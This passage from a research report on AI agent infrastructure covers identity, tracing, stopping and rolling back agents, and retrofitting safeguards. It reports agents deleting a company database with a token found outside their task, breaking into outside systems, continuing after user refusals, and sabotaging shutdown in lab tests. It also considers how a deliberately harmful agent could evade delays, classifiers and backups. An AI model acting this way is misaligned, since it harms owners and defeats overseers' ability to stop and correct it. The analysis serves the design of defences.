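The user could describe the limits in ordinary language. A language model would translate them into precise rules for the user to approve, and conventional software would enforce those rules. South and colleagues consider instructions in a prompt too unreliable for enforcing limits, because a model can misread them or be manipulated by malicious text.

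The scheme builds on the existing login standards OAuth and OpenID Connect, but the delegation token is new. Companies are still demonstrating how to combine such proofs with payments. PYMNTS's *Circle and Proof Help Businesses Trust AI Agent Transactions* (2026) reports on one demonstration planned for a financial technology conference in October.

Websites already use a simpler scheme, Web Bot Auth, to check which service sent a request. The agent's operator creates a matching pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address it controls. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the public key's address, the time of signing and an expiry time. The website, or a company that handles its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature. The website then decides how to treat the request. According to Akamai's *The new reality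 of automated traffic*, the company's customers can allow, challenge, delay or block requests that pass the check.

A valid signature shows only that someone holding a key published at that address signed the request, according to *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of the standard. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) similarly argues that knowing who sent a request doesn't tell a site whether to accept it. A delegation token could supply the missing proof that someone authorised the request, so the two schemes would work well together.

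The signature may not even identify a particular agent. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon signs its agents' browser traffic with one key for the whole service, though it plans separate keys for each customer. A shop that received a fraudulent order signed with the shared key would know to contact Amazon, but would need Amazon's records to find the customer.

In May 2025 the internet company Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth, which lets bots sign their web requests to show who runs them. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, while Google signs only some and calls its version experimental. Visa and Mastercard have built schemes for agents' purchases on Web Bot Auth. In September 2026 a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, adopted the Web Bot Auth draft.

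A related draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish an agent's purpose and expected request rate. These would be the operator's own claims, so a site that wanted certification would still need an independent assessor.

### Official work and developers' disclosures

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened its work on the subject in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST asked businesses how they identify agents, control their access and audit what they do (NIST, 2026). It also asked about non-repudiation, meaning evidence that stops someone from later denying an action. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports more than 600 formal responses.

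NIST has since published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is the US government's current term for AI). The next step would be a demonstration with commercially available technology. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that NIST would turn the results into a practical guide for organisations that use agents. Such a guide could help a bank keep track of its own agents but wouldn't make other people's agents identify themselves to the bank.

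Several international standards bodies are also involved. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) found less duplication between the two main web and internet bodies than one might expect. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that engineers at the IETF's latest meeting discussed how to distinguish the identity of a piece of software from that of one running copy, so the basic unit of an agent ID is still under discussion.

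Developers disclose little in the meantime. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information about 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025 for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. For 21 of the agents, they found no documentation that people are told by default that they are dealing with an AI system. The developers of seven agents published stable technical names and IP addresses that websites could use to recognise them. Six agents presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

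Information about safety was also scarce. Staufer and colleagues found evidence of outside testing for three agents and no information either way for 23. A developer may do more safety work than it publishes, and only four companies gave substantive comments on their entries. But a customer choosing an agent has to rely on the same public information.

The index also shows why naming one responsible party can be difficult. Business software companies such as HubSpot let customers configure their own agents. Because HubSpot can't foresee every use and its customers can't inspect the underlying model, identity binding might need to name both HubSpot and the customer and leave a court or a contract to divide responsibility.

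### Tracing an agent that never registered

During OpenAI's security tests in July 2026, its models broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but had no standard way to trace the agent to OpenAI from the traffic. OpenAI had separately noticed something wrong with its test, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

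Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace such agents without registering them first. Many agents send what they read to a model on an AI company's servers, where the company records it under a customer's account. To use these records, an authorised investigator, such as a platform's abuse team or the police, places distinctive content where the agent will read it, for example an invented order number in a conversation with a suspected scam agent. The investigator then gives AI companies the content and a narrow time window, and they search their logs for the account that received it.

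An invented number works well if the agent's owner isn't trying to hide. The companies could recover every such code that reached the model, although software that summarises web pages sometimes removed codes before they reached it. A scammer could also remove them deliberately. For these cases, Chocron and colleagues planted combinations of subtler properties, such as writing style, topic and page layout. Rewording a message leaves many of these intact, and removing them can also remove information the agent needs.

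They tested this on simulated conversations, web pages and hacking exercises. When nobody tried to evade the method, it found about 96% or more of the marked sessions of each kind. At the chosen settings, it also falsely matched some unmarked sessions, from 1.5% of conversations to 10.6% of web pages. If 10,000 unrelated conversations took place during the time window, a 1.5% rate would put 150 innocent accounts on the list. A stricter rule cut the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 accounts, but found only 79% of the marked conversations. An AI company would therefore need other evidence before suspending anyone.

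Simple rewording had little effect on detection in web pages and hacking exercises and a moderate effect in conversations. A scammer who knew the list of possible properties could reduce detection in conversations from 96% to 19%. Planting more properties made this harder. In a separate test with nine properties instead of five, the method still found about 85% of the marked conversations after such an attack, and the rewriting removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages.

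The method also works only if the investigator can reach the agent or predict where it will go next, and if the AI company keeps logs and cooperates. A match identifies an account, so someone still has to establish who is behind it. The method can't trace agents that run entirely on their owner's computers, because no AI company sees what they read.

### When the model behind a credential changes

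A credential that names only a user or a product stays the same when the model changes. A Web Bot Auth address also stays the same, even when the operator changes its keys. This continuity helps sites recognise an operator they trust, but it also lets a much more capable model use its predecessor's reputation from the first day.

On 1 January, a user gives an agent permission to spend $500 a month. On 10 March, before the agent has bought anything that month, the developer switches it to a much stronger model. If the permission has no end date, the new model could spend $5,000 by the end of the year without anyone reconsidering the permission. Three designs would reduce this amount.

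| Design | Most the new model could spend before the permission ends or someone reviews it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The permission expires on 30 June | $2,000 | In use for access tokens and payment mandates |
| The user must renew it on the first of each month | $500 | Similar checks exist for some actions and changes of access |
| It covers only a model version that someone has assessed | $0 | A proposal, apart from controls within some products |

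Expiry is the easiest to introduce, because the shop and the bank can check a date without knowing anything about the model. But a permission can outlast its token, since software can often obtain a new token without asking the user. The $2,000 limit holds only if the permission itself ends.

Monthly renewal lets the user review recent purchases and check whether the model has changed. ChatGPT already asks for fresh approval of trades and wider access, but OpenAI describes no such step for a new model. A user with what South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue" might still click "renew" every month without looking, and the new model could then spend the full $5,000.

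A credential tied to the model version would deal with the change. South and colleagues don't propose one, but their tokens could support it. The delegation token can refer to the agent's token by a hash, a short code computed from that token's contents. If the agent's token named the model version, a new version would change the hash, and the user's old permission would no longer match. The bookshop would then refuse the order until the user approved the new model, perhaps on the advice of an independent assessor.

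ChatGPT's business controls over models come close to this, but they operate inside OpenAI's product. A bookshop or bank can't use them to check which model placed an order, and would have to take the developer's word for it. Chan and colleagues list as an open problem how anyone can verify that a certificate belongs to the agent they are dealing with.

Choosing what to assess is also difficult. In the AI Agent Index, nine of the 30 agents let users choose between models from different companies, and OpenAI's Dots can use several models for one job. A credential could list several approved versions, but the harness and tools also affect what an agent does. An agent's behaviour may also change without a change of version, for example as it builds up memories. Chan and colleagues therefore ask when a certificate should lapse. Combining a version check with an expiry date would cover sudden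 changes of model and gradual changes in the agent.

The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that delegation needs both a limit that others can verify and rules for maintaining that limit as the work changes. Most proposals it describes deal with changes during a task, such as one agent passing work to another. Replacing the model could be treated as another such change.

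The main drawback of version checks is delay. If a developer releases a new model every six weeks and each assessment takes two weeks, users will spend a third of the time waiting for the latest model. Their agents could keep running on the old one in the meantime. An assessor could also approve minor updates automatically and save full assessments for large increases in ability. This would work only if the assessor did the job properly, which TRUSTe often did not.

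### Privacy, theft and agents outside the system

Tracing agents could also expose the people who use them. In Flanagan's example, someone asks an agent for an affordable flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline that sees the full request learns far more than it would from a visit to its website. If every service received the same identifier, companies could combine such details into a profile. Chan and colleagues add that reduced anonymity could discourage whistleblowers.

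Better design can answer part of this objection. As Flanagan notes, an agent can prove that it has authority without naming the person who granted it. The bookshop needs to know that the $500 limit covers an order, but it doesn't need to know who the customer's doctor is. An agent could also use separate credentials for work and private life. Meunier and Major advise against tying a signing key to an individual, so a site would see the company behind an agent instead of the user. But for the system to provide accountability, someone must still keep a record that links the agent to a real person, and that record could leak.

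A thief who obtains an agent's private key can sign requests in the operator's name, and the records will appear to show that the operator sent them. Web Bot Auth has no way to cancel a key everywhere at once. The operator can remove a stolen key from the published list, but a site that saves the list for 24 hours may accept the key for another day.

Short expiry times help against a different attack, in which someone copies a signed request and reuses its signature. Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo. Neither limit would stop a thief who had the key, because the thief could make new signatures. A spending cap enforced by the bank would still limit the loss to $500 a month.

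Locally run agents are harder to deal with because they can choose not to sign, and a missing signature doesn't show whether a visitor is a person, an ordinary program or an agent. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) therefore advises checking any credentials an agent offers and limiting important actions in every case. A service could cap spending, ask the customer for fresh confirmation before an unusual payment, and send a receipt so that the customer can challenge the payment. These measures protect the customer even if the service doesn't know whether an agent was involved.

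A capable successor might also obtain credentials for itself. It could abandon a web address with a bad reputation and publish keys at a new one, which Web Bot Auth doesn't try to prevent. It could borrow another agent's credentials, or persuade someone to sign a delegation token. Tight limits on newcomers, or personhood credentials, would make new identities less useful. Some delegation schemes use cryptography to ensure that an agent can't pass on more authority than it has. If our agent hired five others, it could divide its $500 among them but couldn't give each $500.

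These limits would not stop a successor from collecting permissions from many people. South and colleagues argue that limits enforced outside the model still work when the model is misaligned or someone has tricked it. This is true of each permission separately, but many small permissions could together give one model access to a large sum, as with payment mandates. No single bookshop or user would see the total, although the company running the model could.

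## Stopping agents and undoing what they did

An agent that has ordered 400 magazine subscriptions can keep ordering more even after its owner is identified. Interruption halts an agent that is still running, and rollback voids or undoes what it has already done, in this case by cancelling the first 400 subscriptions.

Stopping an agent and undoing its actions are not substitutes for each other, because a stopped agent leaves its orders in place, and an agent that is still running can repeat an order the publisher has just cancelled. A stop can also come too late, after the agent has finished its work, and some actions, such as emailing a password to a stranger, can't be undone even if somebody asks at once.

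Stopping an agent can also do harm. If an agent cancels a hotel booking to make a cheaper one, and its owner stops it between the two steps, the traveller has no room. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares this kind of problem to shutting down a chemical plant, where operators have to follow a set order because an abrupt halt can cause an explosion or a leak.

### Where a stop can take effect

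Perez, a law professor, points out that ordinary software carries out a model's requests, so someone can stop an agent by conventional means, such as closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. But different companies control these stopping points, and using one rarely stops everything. The last column shows which ways of stopping an agent remain if it runs on its owner's computer with an open model.

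| Where | Who controls it | What a stop there misses | If the agent runs locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The AI company that runs it | Requests already sent to tools | Only the owner can stop it |
| Agent software | The user or the company hosting the agent | Jobs that other services have accepted, and copies started elsewhere | Only the owner can stop it |
| Credential | The user or the service that issued it | Anything the agent can do without it | Still works |
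| Tool server | Its operator | Other tools and ordinary websites | Works if somebody else runs the server |
| Payment network | A bank, card company or stablecoin issuer | Anything that needs no payment | Works for cards, and for stablecoins the issuer can freeze |
| Receiving service | The shop, bank or website | The agent's dealings with everyone else | Works if the service detects the agent |

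Perez adds the computer chips and the power supply, which the owner of a local agent also controls unless the police seize the machine. The remaining places to stop the agent are the services it deals with. This works only if those services notice something wrong, so Chan and colleagues suggest that businesses and other agents report incidents involving locally run agents.

A receiving service can stop an attack by agents without outside help. According to Perez, Hugging Face stopped about 700 attacking agents four days before OpenAI recognised them as its own. But Hugging Face could not have kept the same agents away from another company.

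Whoever receives a stop command also has to check who sent it. Perez recounts a case in which a stranger changed a display name to match the owner's, and that was enough to get an agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator rights.

### What a court can order

A court can't order a program to do anything, so it has to find a person or company that controls one of these places. In the simplest case, it orders the agent's operator to stop, as the injunction Amazon briefly won against Perplexity would have done. A court can also issue orders against people nobody has identified. Perez cites an English case in which the High Court barred unknown defendants from spreading intimate images taken from a lost phone. Such an order has little effect until someone finds the defendants, which is one reason for the agent IDs described in the previous section.

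Courts can avoid this difficulty by ordering an intermediary to act. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that Google could be required to remove certain links from searches for a person's name, so that the person didn't have to pursue each website separately. A similar order might require a cloud company to shut down an agent's server. A court can also target the technology. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a court order requiring it to delete its facial-recognition models and stop using such systems in its shops for five years. The company confirmed the deletion in a sworn statement, because outsiders can't easily check that no copy of a model remains. Deletion isn't a realistic remedy for an open model that thousands of people have downloaded.

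All these orders assume that the recipient has the technical means to comply. A US export-control directive, though not a court order, shows how that assumption can fail. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access returned only on 1 July.

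Few laws require companies to build such switches. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only three of these, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system in operation. The EU's AI Act requires a stop button or similar procedure on high-risk systems, but gives no public authority the power to use it. None of the 40 covers the servers an agent runs on. Perez proposes a duty to maintain a working stop at each site and emergency powers for public authorities over infrastructure such as servers.

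Perez had two language models classify entries in a public database of AI incidents to see how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. In about 80% of 1,213 cases, nothing interrupted the system. Companies, regulators, courts and service providers made 209 of the 241 stops, and automatic cut-offs inside the system made the other 32. Where a stop was possible in principle but nobody could carry it out, the usual reason was a lack of legal authority, but in 30 of 35 such cases involving autonomous systems it was a lack of technology.

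These figures are weak evidence about software agents, because only six of those 30 cases involved one. Most of the others involved vehicles or robots. The database also records things that went wrong, so it probably misses many stops that worked.

Courts are also slow. They mostly act after the harm, and only after somebody has noticed it and brought a case. A court order may keep an agent from returning, but stopping it during an incident requires controls that already work.

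### Approval that becomes a habit

One such control is an oversight layer, which Chan and colleagues describe as a monitor that detects when someone should step in and a way for them to do so. A person or a trusted program could, for example, reject an action or supply missing information. Chan and colleagues warn that people might ignore alerts that are too frequent or hard to understand, much as they ignore terms of service.

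Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

A more informative test used commands known to be dangerous. The software site Hyrax reports that human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a separate model that judged each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its performance didn't decline. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing manual approval with the classifier by default on most plans, which also lets its agent work longer without interruption. The company had a commercial interest in the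 result, but that can't easily explain such a large gap.

Some users stop reviewing what agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved everything in advance. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software workers said they had given up reviewing agents' work because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. One worker refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route.

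People seem to read more carefully when asked to approve something larger. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some users must reject plans because they dislike them, not because they are worried about safety. Still, a few requests to approve whole tasks or irreversible actions should get more attention than a hundred requests to approve single commands.

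### Which actions can be undone

Asking only about irreversible actions requires knowing which ones they are.

| Kind of action | Example | What putting it right requires |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable | Editing a file that has saved versions | A complete earlier copy and permission to put it back |
| Reversible by agreement or law | A card charge | A merchant or bank that will cooperate, usually within a time limit |
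| Compensable only | Missing a deadline for a client | Payment that makes up for the loss, since the deadline has passed |
| Irreversible | Disclosing a secret, a final blockchain transfer, physical injury | Prevention beforehand, since later measures can only limit the harm |

The same action can belong in different rows. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. Editing a private document meets all three if the software saves old versions. Editing a public price list may not, because a customer could order at the wrong price before anyone corrects it.

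Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. Their draft labels mark 115 of the 203 tools that change something (57%) as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, the new ratings matched the draft in 75 cases and were more cautious in 67. Even people who design such a scheme can find it hard to agree on what counts as undoing an action.

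Undoing an agent's action can also destroy legitimate work. Suppose an agent adds a table to a database by mistake and a colleague then enters a customer's details in it. Deleting the table returns the database to its earlier state but erases those details. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem when they restored whole files from saved copies. A method that merged the versions kept later edits to other paragraphs and did not proceed when two edits overlapped.

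### Undo and damage limits in software

GoEx, which Shishir Patil and colleagues published in 2024, was an early system of this kind for language models. Chan and colleagues note that it could return to a previously saved state. GoEx combined undo with damage confinement, which means restricting in advance what an action can affect. For example, a program that can't unsend an agent's emails can limit whom the agent may write to.

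Newer systems develop both ideas. *POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, which keeps a list of the agent's actions so that a separate undo agent can reverse them. If an agent creates a folder and then moves a file into it, the undo agent has to move the file out before deleting the folder. POLAR itself looks for a way to undo each action before the agent takes it, and rejects actions that score too low for reversibility.

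*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working memory together with the files and programs it was using. Restoring only one of them can cause new mistakes. For example, if only the memory is restored to a point before the agent paid a bill, the agent may pay it a second time. AgentRewind also keeps a record of earlier attempts, so the agent can try something else.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a system that lets the agent work on local data but holds back outside effects that nobody can reverse, such as emails, until the system has checked the whole task. This could catch a harmful combination of steps that look innocent separately, such as reading a customer list and then writing to a stranger. It suits tasks in which the agent doesn't need a reply halfway through.

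It is safer to have conventional software undo an agent's actions than to have the agent do it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the model, while trying to reverse an error, mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its main database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database with a single request to its hosting company, Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the request also deleted the backups stored with the database and caused a 30-hour outage.

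The agent decided on its own that deleting a database would help fix an unrelated problem, and it looked for a credential that would let it do so. According to the founder's account, quoted in The Daily WTF, it found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. When a person deleted a database through Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, but a deletion request from a program took effect immediately. Railway eventually recovered the data and has since applied the 48-hour delay to programs as well.

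Several safeguards could have helped, but not equally:

- **A stop button** would probably have been useless, since the deletion took nine seconds.
- **An approval request** might have worked, but the command identified the database only by a string of letters and digits. A tired user could easily have approved it.
- **A narrower token** would have blocked this request. Railway offered tokens limited to one project, but even one of those might have allowed deletion within the project. PocketOS needed a token that could only change web addresses.
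- **The 48-hour delay** would have turned a 30-hour outage into a deletion that somebody could cancel, whatever token the agent found.

The delay is the most robust of these because it doesn't require anyone to foresee the agent's mistake. Railway had already built it, but only for the route that human users took. Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens, and writes that an agent can't go rogue there. At most, that is true of agents that use only the MCP server, and this one called the API directly.

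### What a ten-minute delay buys

Suppose a faulty agent takes ten actions a second, and its owner notices after five minutes. By then it has taken 3,000 actions, and without a delay, all of them have taken effect. If the receiving service holds each action for ten minutes, the owner has another five minutes to cancel all 3,000 before the first takes effect.

In general, the number of final actions is r × (D − W), where r is the agent's speed, D is the time until someone cancels the actions and W is the length of the delay. If D is shorter than W, the number is zero. An owner who needed 12 minutes instead of five would be too late to cancel the first two minutes' actions, or 1,200. Ten actions a second is not extreme. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged accident in which Claude Code deleted more than 460 files a second.

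This protection makes honest users wait. A ten-minute delay hardly matters for a magazine renewal, but it would prevent someone from buying concert tickets that sell out in three minutes. Delays also add up when each step depends on the last, so a task with six such steps would take an hour longer. A delay can also do harm, for example by holding back an urgent security fix. Railway's 48-hour delay is a nuisance for a customer who wants to erase leaked personal data at once.

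A service can reduce these drawbacks by delaying only actions that are both hard to reverse and unusual for the customer. It might let a $72 renewal through immediately but hold an order for 400 subscriptions. The hold has to come before the action takes effect, so an email service would have to hold a message before sending it. Market trading pauses are similar, but they halt everyone's trades at once.

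### Who pays for careless agents

If undoing mistakes is free, people have less reason to prevent them. Chan and colleagues call this moral hazard. Developers might spend less on oversight and users might stop checking, while the banks and merchants that reverse transactions bear the cost. Merchants would also find it harder to predict demand if agents' owners often cancelled orders.

Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing from insurance by charging users a premium or making them pay part of each loss. Suppose checking an agent's order takes $5 worth of a user's time and prevents a 1% chance of a $1,000 mistake. The check is worth $10 on average to a user who bears the whole loss, so that user should make it. If rollback is free, the mistake costs the user nothing, and skipping the check saves $5. If the user has to pay the first $600 of any loss, the check is worth $6 on average, which is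 again more than it costs.

This works less well for people who can't judge what their agent is doing. Charging them $600 would punish them for a fault that only the developer could have found. It would make more sense for the developer to pay that share, especially if the same fault affects thousands of users.

### Mistakes and deliberate harm

Most of these safeguards depend on the agent not trying to defeat them. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database didn't hide what it had done, so its owner noticed quickly. A capable agent doing damage on purpose could make changes that look normal and keep them hidden until the delay had passed. If it corrupted a few records a day and nobody noticed for a week, a 48-hour delay would save only the last two days' records.

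Such an agent could also keep trying. If a classifier blocks 89% of dangerous commands and judges each one independently, an agent that makes five different attempts has a 44% chance (1 − 0.89⁵) of getting at least one through. Suspending the agent after the first blocked command would keep the chance at 11%, the same as for a single attempt, but would also interrupt many legitimate tasks.

An agent might attack the safeguards first. Perez describes Triton, malware written to reprogram the controllers that shut a plant down safely. Investigators found it in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, only because it accidentally triggered a shutdown. An agent could similarly delete backups before touching the data, or flood a reviewer with false alarms.

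In laboratory tests that Perez reviews, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction to the developer's standing instructions, which are supposed to take priority, made most models more likely to resist. These situations were artificial, and in a test with more realistic and harmless tasks the rate was about 16%. The results are a good reason not to rely on instructions alone, though they don't show how often deployed agents would resist.

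Safeguards that the agent can't change, such as a bank's spending cap, are more reliable. An off-site backup is safe from an agent that deletes everything it can reach, as long as the agent can't read a file containing the backup's key. The PocketOS incident is a reason to give as much attention to where that key is stored as to the backup itself.

Rollback offers the least protection when a capable agent steals information. Copying a customer list leaves the original intact, so the owner may not notice the theft and may have nothing to restore. Revoking the agent's credential afterwards would prevent further copying but wouldn't retrieve the list. The owner's best protection is to limit, before the agent starts work, what it can read and where it can send data.

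## Adding safeguards to infrastructure already in use

The overhang argument's fifth premise is that people could not withdraw or tighten the infrastructure in time. One company can add some safeguards alone, as Railway did when it extended its 48-hour delay to programs. Other safeguards, such as a credential that names the model version, would require thousands of shops, banks and developers to change their systems. Agent infrastructure is too new to show how long that takes, but the operators of some older networks tried to add safeguards after much of the world had come to depend on those networks.

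### Why a safer protocol can fail to spread

Lock-in means that a widely adopted system is hard to leave or change because its value depends on others using it too. Suppose 1,000 shops each earn $100 a day from agents that use a common protocol, and a safer protocol would save each shop $5 a day in fraud. If all the shops and agents switched on the same day, every shop would be $5 a day better off. But a shop that switched alone would lose $100 a day, because no agent could reach it. Chan and colleagues point out that leaving a common protocol can reduce traffic, while the benefits may come only after enough others have left too.

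A shop can avoid this loss by supporting both protocols. But a dishonest agent can then choose the old one, so the shop saves little on fraud until it switches the old protocol off.

Some companies also profit from lock-in. Chan and colleagues suggest that a developer might make its reputation system for agents incompatible with rival systems. An agent that switched systems would lose its record, much as a restaurant can't transfer its Yelp profile to Google.

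### The day YouTube's traffic went to Pakistan

The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) directs traffic between the separately run networks that make up the internet. Each network announces which addresses it can reach, and its neighbours pass the announcement on. BGP itself has no way to check whether an announcement is true. When two announcements overlap, routers follow the one that covers the smaller range of addresses.

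In February 2008 Pakistan's government decided to block YouTube because of a video. *YouTube Hijacked* (Brown, Underwood and Zmijewski, 2008) reports that Pakistan Telecom apparently began by discarding traffic to 256 of YouTube's addresses inside its own network, which affected only Pakistan. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* reports that at 18:47 UTC on 24 February, Pakistan Telecom announced those addresses to the outside world, and the carrier PCCW Global passed the announcement on. Routers preferred the false announcement because it covered fewer addresses than YouTube's own, which covered 1,024. Within two minutes it had spread as far as it would go.

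YouTube took 80 minutes to respond with more specific route announcements. The hijack ended at 21:01, when PCCW Global withdrew all the routes that Pakistan Telecom had originated.

Network operators were already discussing digital certificates for addresses at the time. In the system they later adopted, the holder of a block of addresses signs a record naming the network allowed to announce it. NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024) explains that these records help only if other networks reject announcements that contradict them. It also reports that on 1 May 2024, 16 years after the YouTube hijack, the records covered most routes for the first time for IPv4, the older and still common type of internet address.

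The share of routes covered by RPKI has kept growing. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) puts it at 60.3% worldwide in early 2026, about six percentage points higher than a year before. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) cites 67.4% for late June, though the two sources may count routes differently.

Actual protection is lower than these figures suggest. If 67% of routes had a record and half of all networks rejected false announcements, a randomly chosen network would reject a false announcement about a third of the time. Large carriers matter more than this average implies, because a false route they reject doesn't reach the networks behind them. Sparkle, a large carrier, began rejecting such routes in February 2026, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating* (2026).

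The records also show only which network may announce an address, so a dishonest network can still claim to be on the path to the right one. A newer type of record helps check the path, but *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (APNIC, 2026) found such records for only about 0.5% of networks.

Adoption can be much faster where somebody is in charge. The network monitoring company Kentik reports that China added records for the vast majority of its routes within weeks. A few large carriers run most of China's internet, which probably made this easier.

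### Free certificates and browser warnings

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, so that nobody in between can read or change the page. It dates from the 1990s, but *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 30–45% of page visits in Google's Chrome browser used it in 2015. By about 2020 the figure had reached 95–99%.

Lower costs were one reason. A website needs a certificate to use HTTPS, and in September 2015 the nonprofit service Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates through automated software. ISRG (2025), the organisation that runs the service, recalls that five sponsors, including Mozilla and Cisco, paid to get it started. By September 2018 Let's Encrypt was issuing a million certificates a day, partly because Shopify and Squarespace had built it into the websites they host, so the owners of those sites could get HTTPS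 with little or no effort.

Browser makers also pushed websites to adopt HTTPS. Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025) reports that Chrome began labelling unencrypted sites "Not Secure" in 2018 and trying HTTPS first for typed addresses in 2021. In 2022, it added an optional warning before opening unencrypted sites. In October 2025, Google announced that this warning would become the default a year later.

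Google could not easily have started with the strictest step. When more than half of visits were unencrypted, a warning before each one would have made the browser almost unusable. Thompson and colleagues write that high adoption of encryption makes stronger measures possible. In a trial of the new default, the median user saw less than one warning a week.

### Chip cards and the magnetic stripe

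The chip in a payment card creates a new code for each transaction, which makes the card very hard to copy. France had chip cards in 1986, but the United States adopted them much later. In 2011 and 2012 the American card networks announced that, from October 2015, if a criminal used a counterfeit copy of a chip card at a shop without a chip terminal, the shop would bear the loss instead of the bank that issued the card.

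The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City reports that less than 5% of in-person credit and ordinary debit card payments used a chip in 2015, compared with nearly 90% in 2022. Digital Transactions' *EMV at 10* puts the cost of preparing for the rule at $10.5 billion, most of it paid by merchants. As the deadline approached, approval of some checkout systems took four to six months.

Counterfeit fraud fell by some measures but not others. Visa (2019) reported that its value at American merchants had dropped 62% since September 2015, and 87% at merchants that had upgraded. The Kansas City Fed looked at debit cards over a longer period. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, counterfeit fraud fell from 9.0 cents per $100 spent in person in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, then rose to 9.1 cents in 2021. On the smaller networks that grew out of cash machines, it fell from 3.2 cents to 1.7 cents over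 the same six years.

One likely reason for the rebound is that American cards kept their magnetic stripes so they would work at older terminals. Criminals copied the stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, so the terminal read the stripe instead. Fraud also moved to remote payments. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* shows that the value of remote card fraud rose between 2015 and 2016 as in-person fraud fell.

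### Signed phone calls

Scammers can make a phone display a false number. American phone companies now use a framework called STIR/SHAKEN to prevent this. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), a proposal from the US telecoms regulator, explains that the company where a call starts signs the caller's number. That company also grades the call A, B or C, based on how much it knows about the customer and the customer's right to use the number. The company that delivers the call checks the signature.

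The telephone industry set up the STIR/SHAKEN call-authentication framework and a body to govern it in 2018, according to that body, STI-GA (2026). A 2019 law required adoption but allowed extensions for companies that would suffer undue hardship. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature that month. TransNexus sells call-authentication software and takes its data from its customers.

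Old equipment explains much of the gap, because the signatures work only on internet-based phone networks. GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026) found that 85% of traffic between the largest carriers carried a signature in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones.

A signature also doesn't guarantee that a caller is honest. The ten phone companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71% of those calls. The grades are still somewhat informative, since TransNexus classed 1.6% of all A calls as robocalls, compared with 7.8% of C calls. In May 2026, the FCC proposed stricter grading, an end to the extensions, and tougher action against companies that let illegal calls through.

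### When retrofitting works

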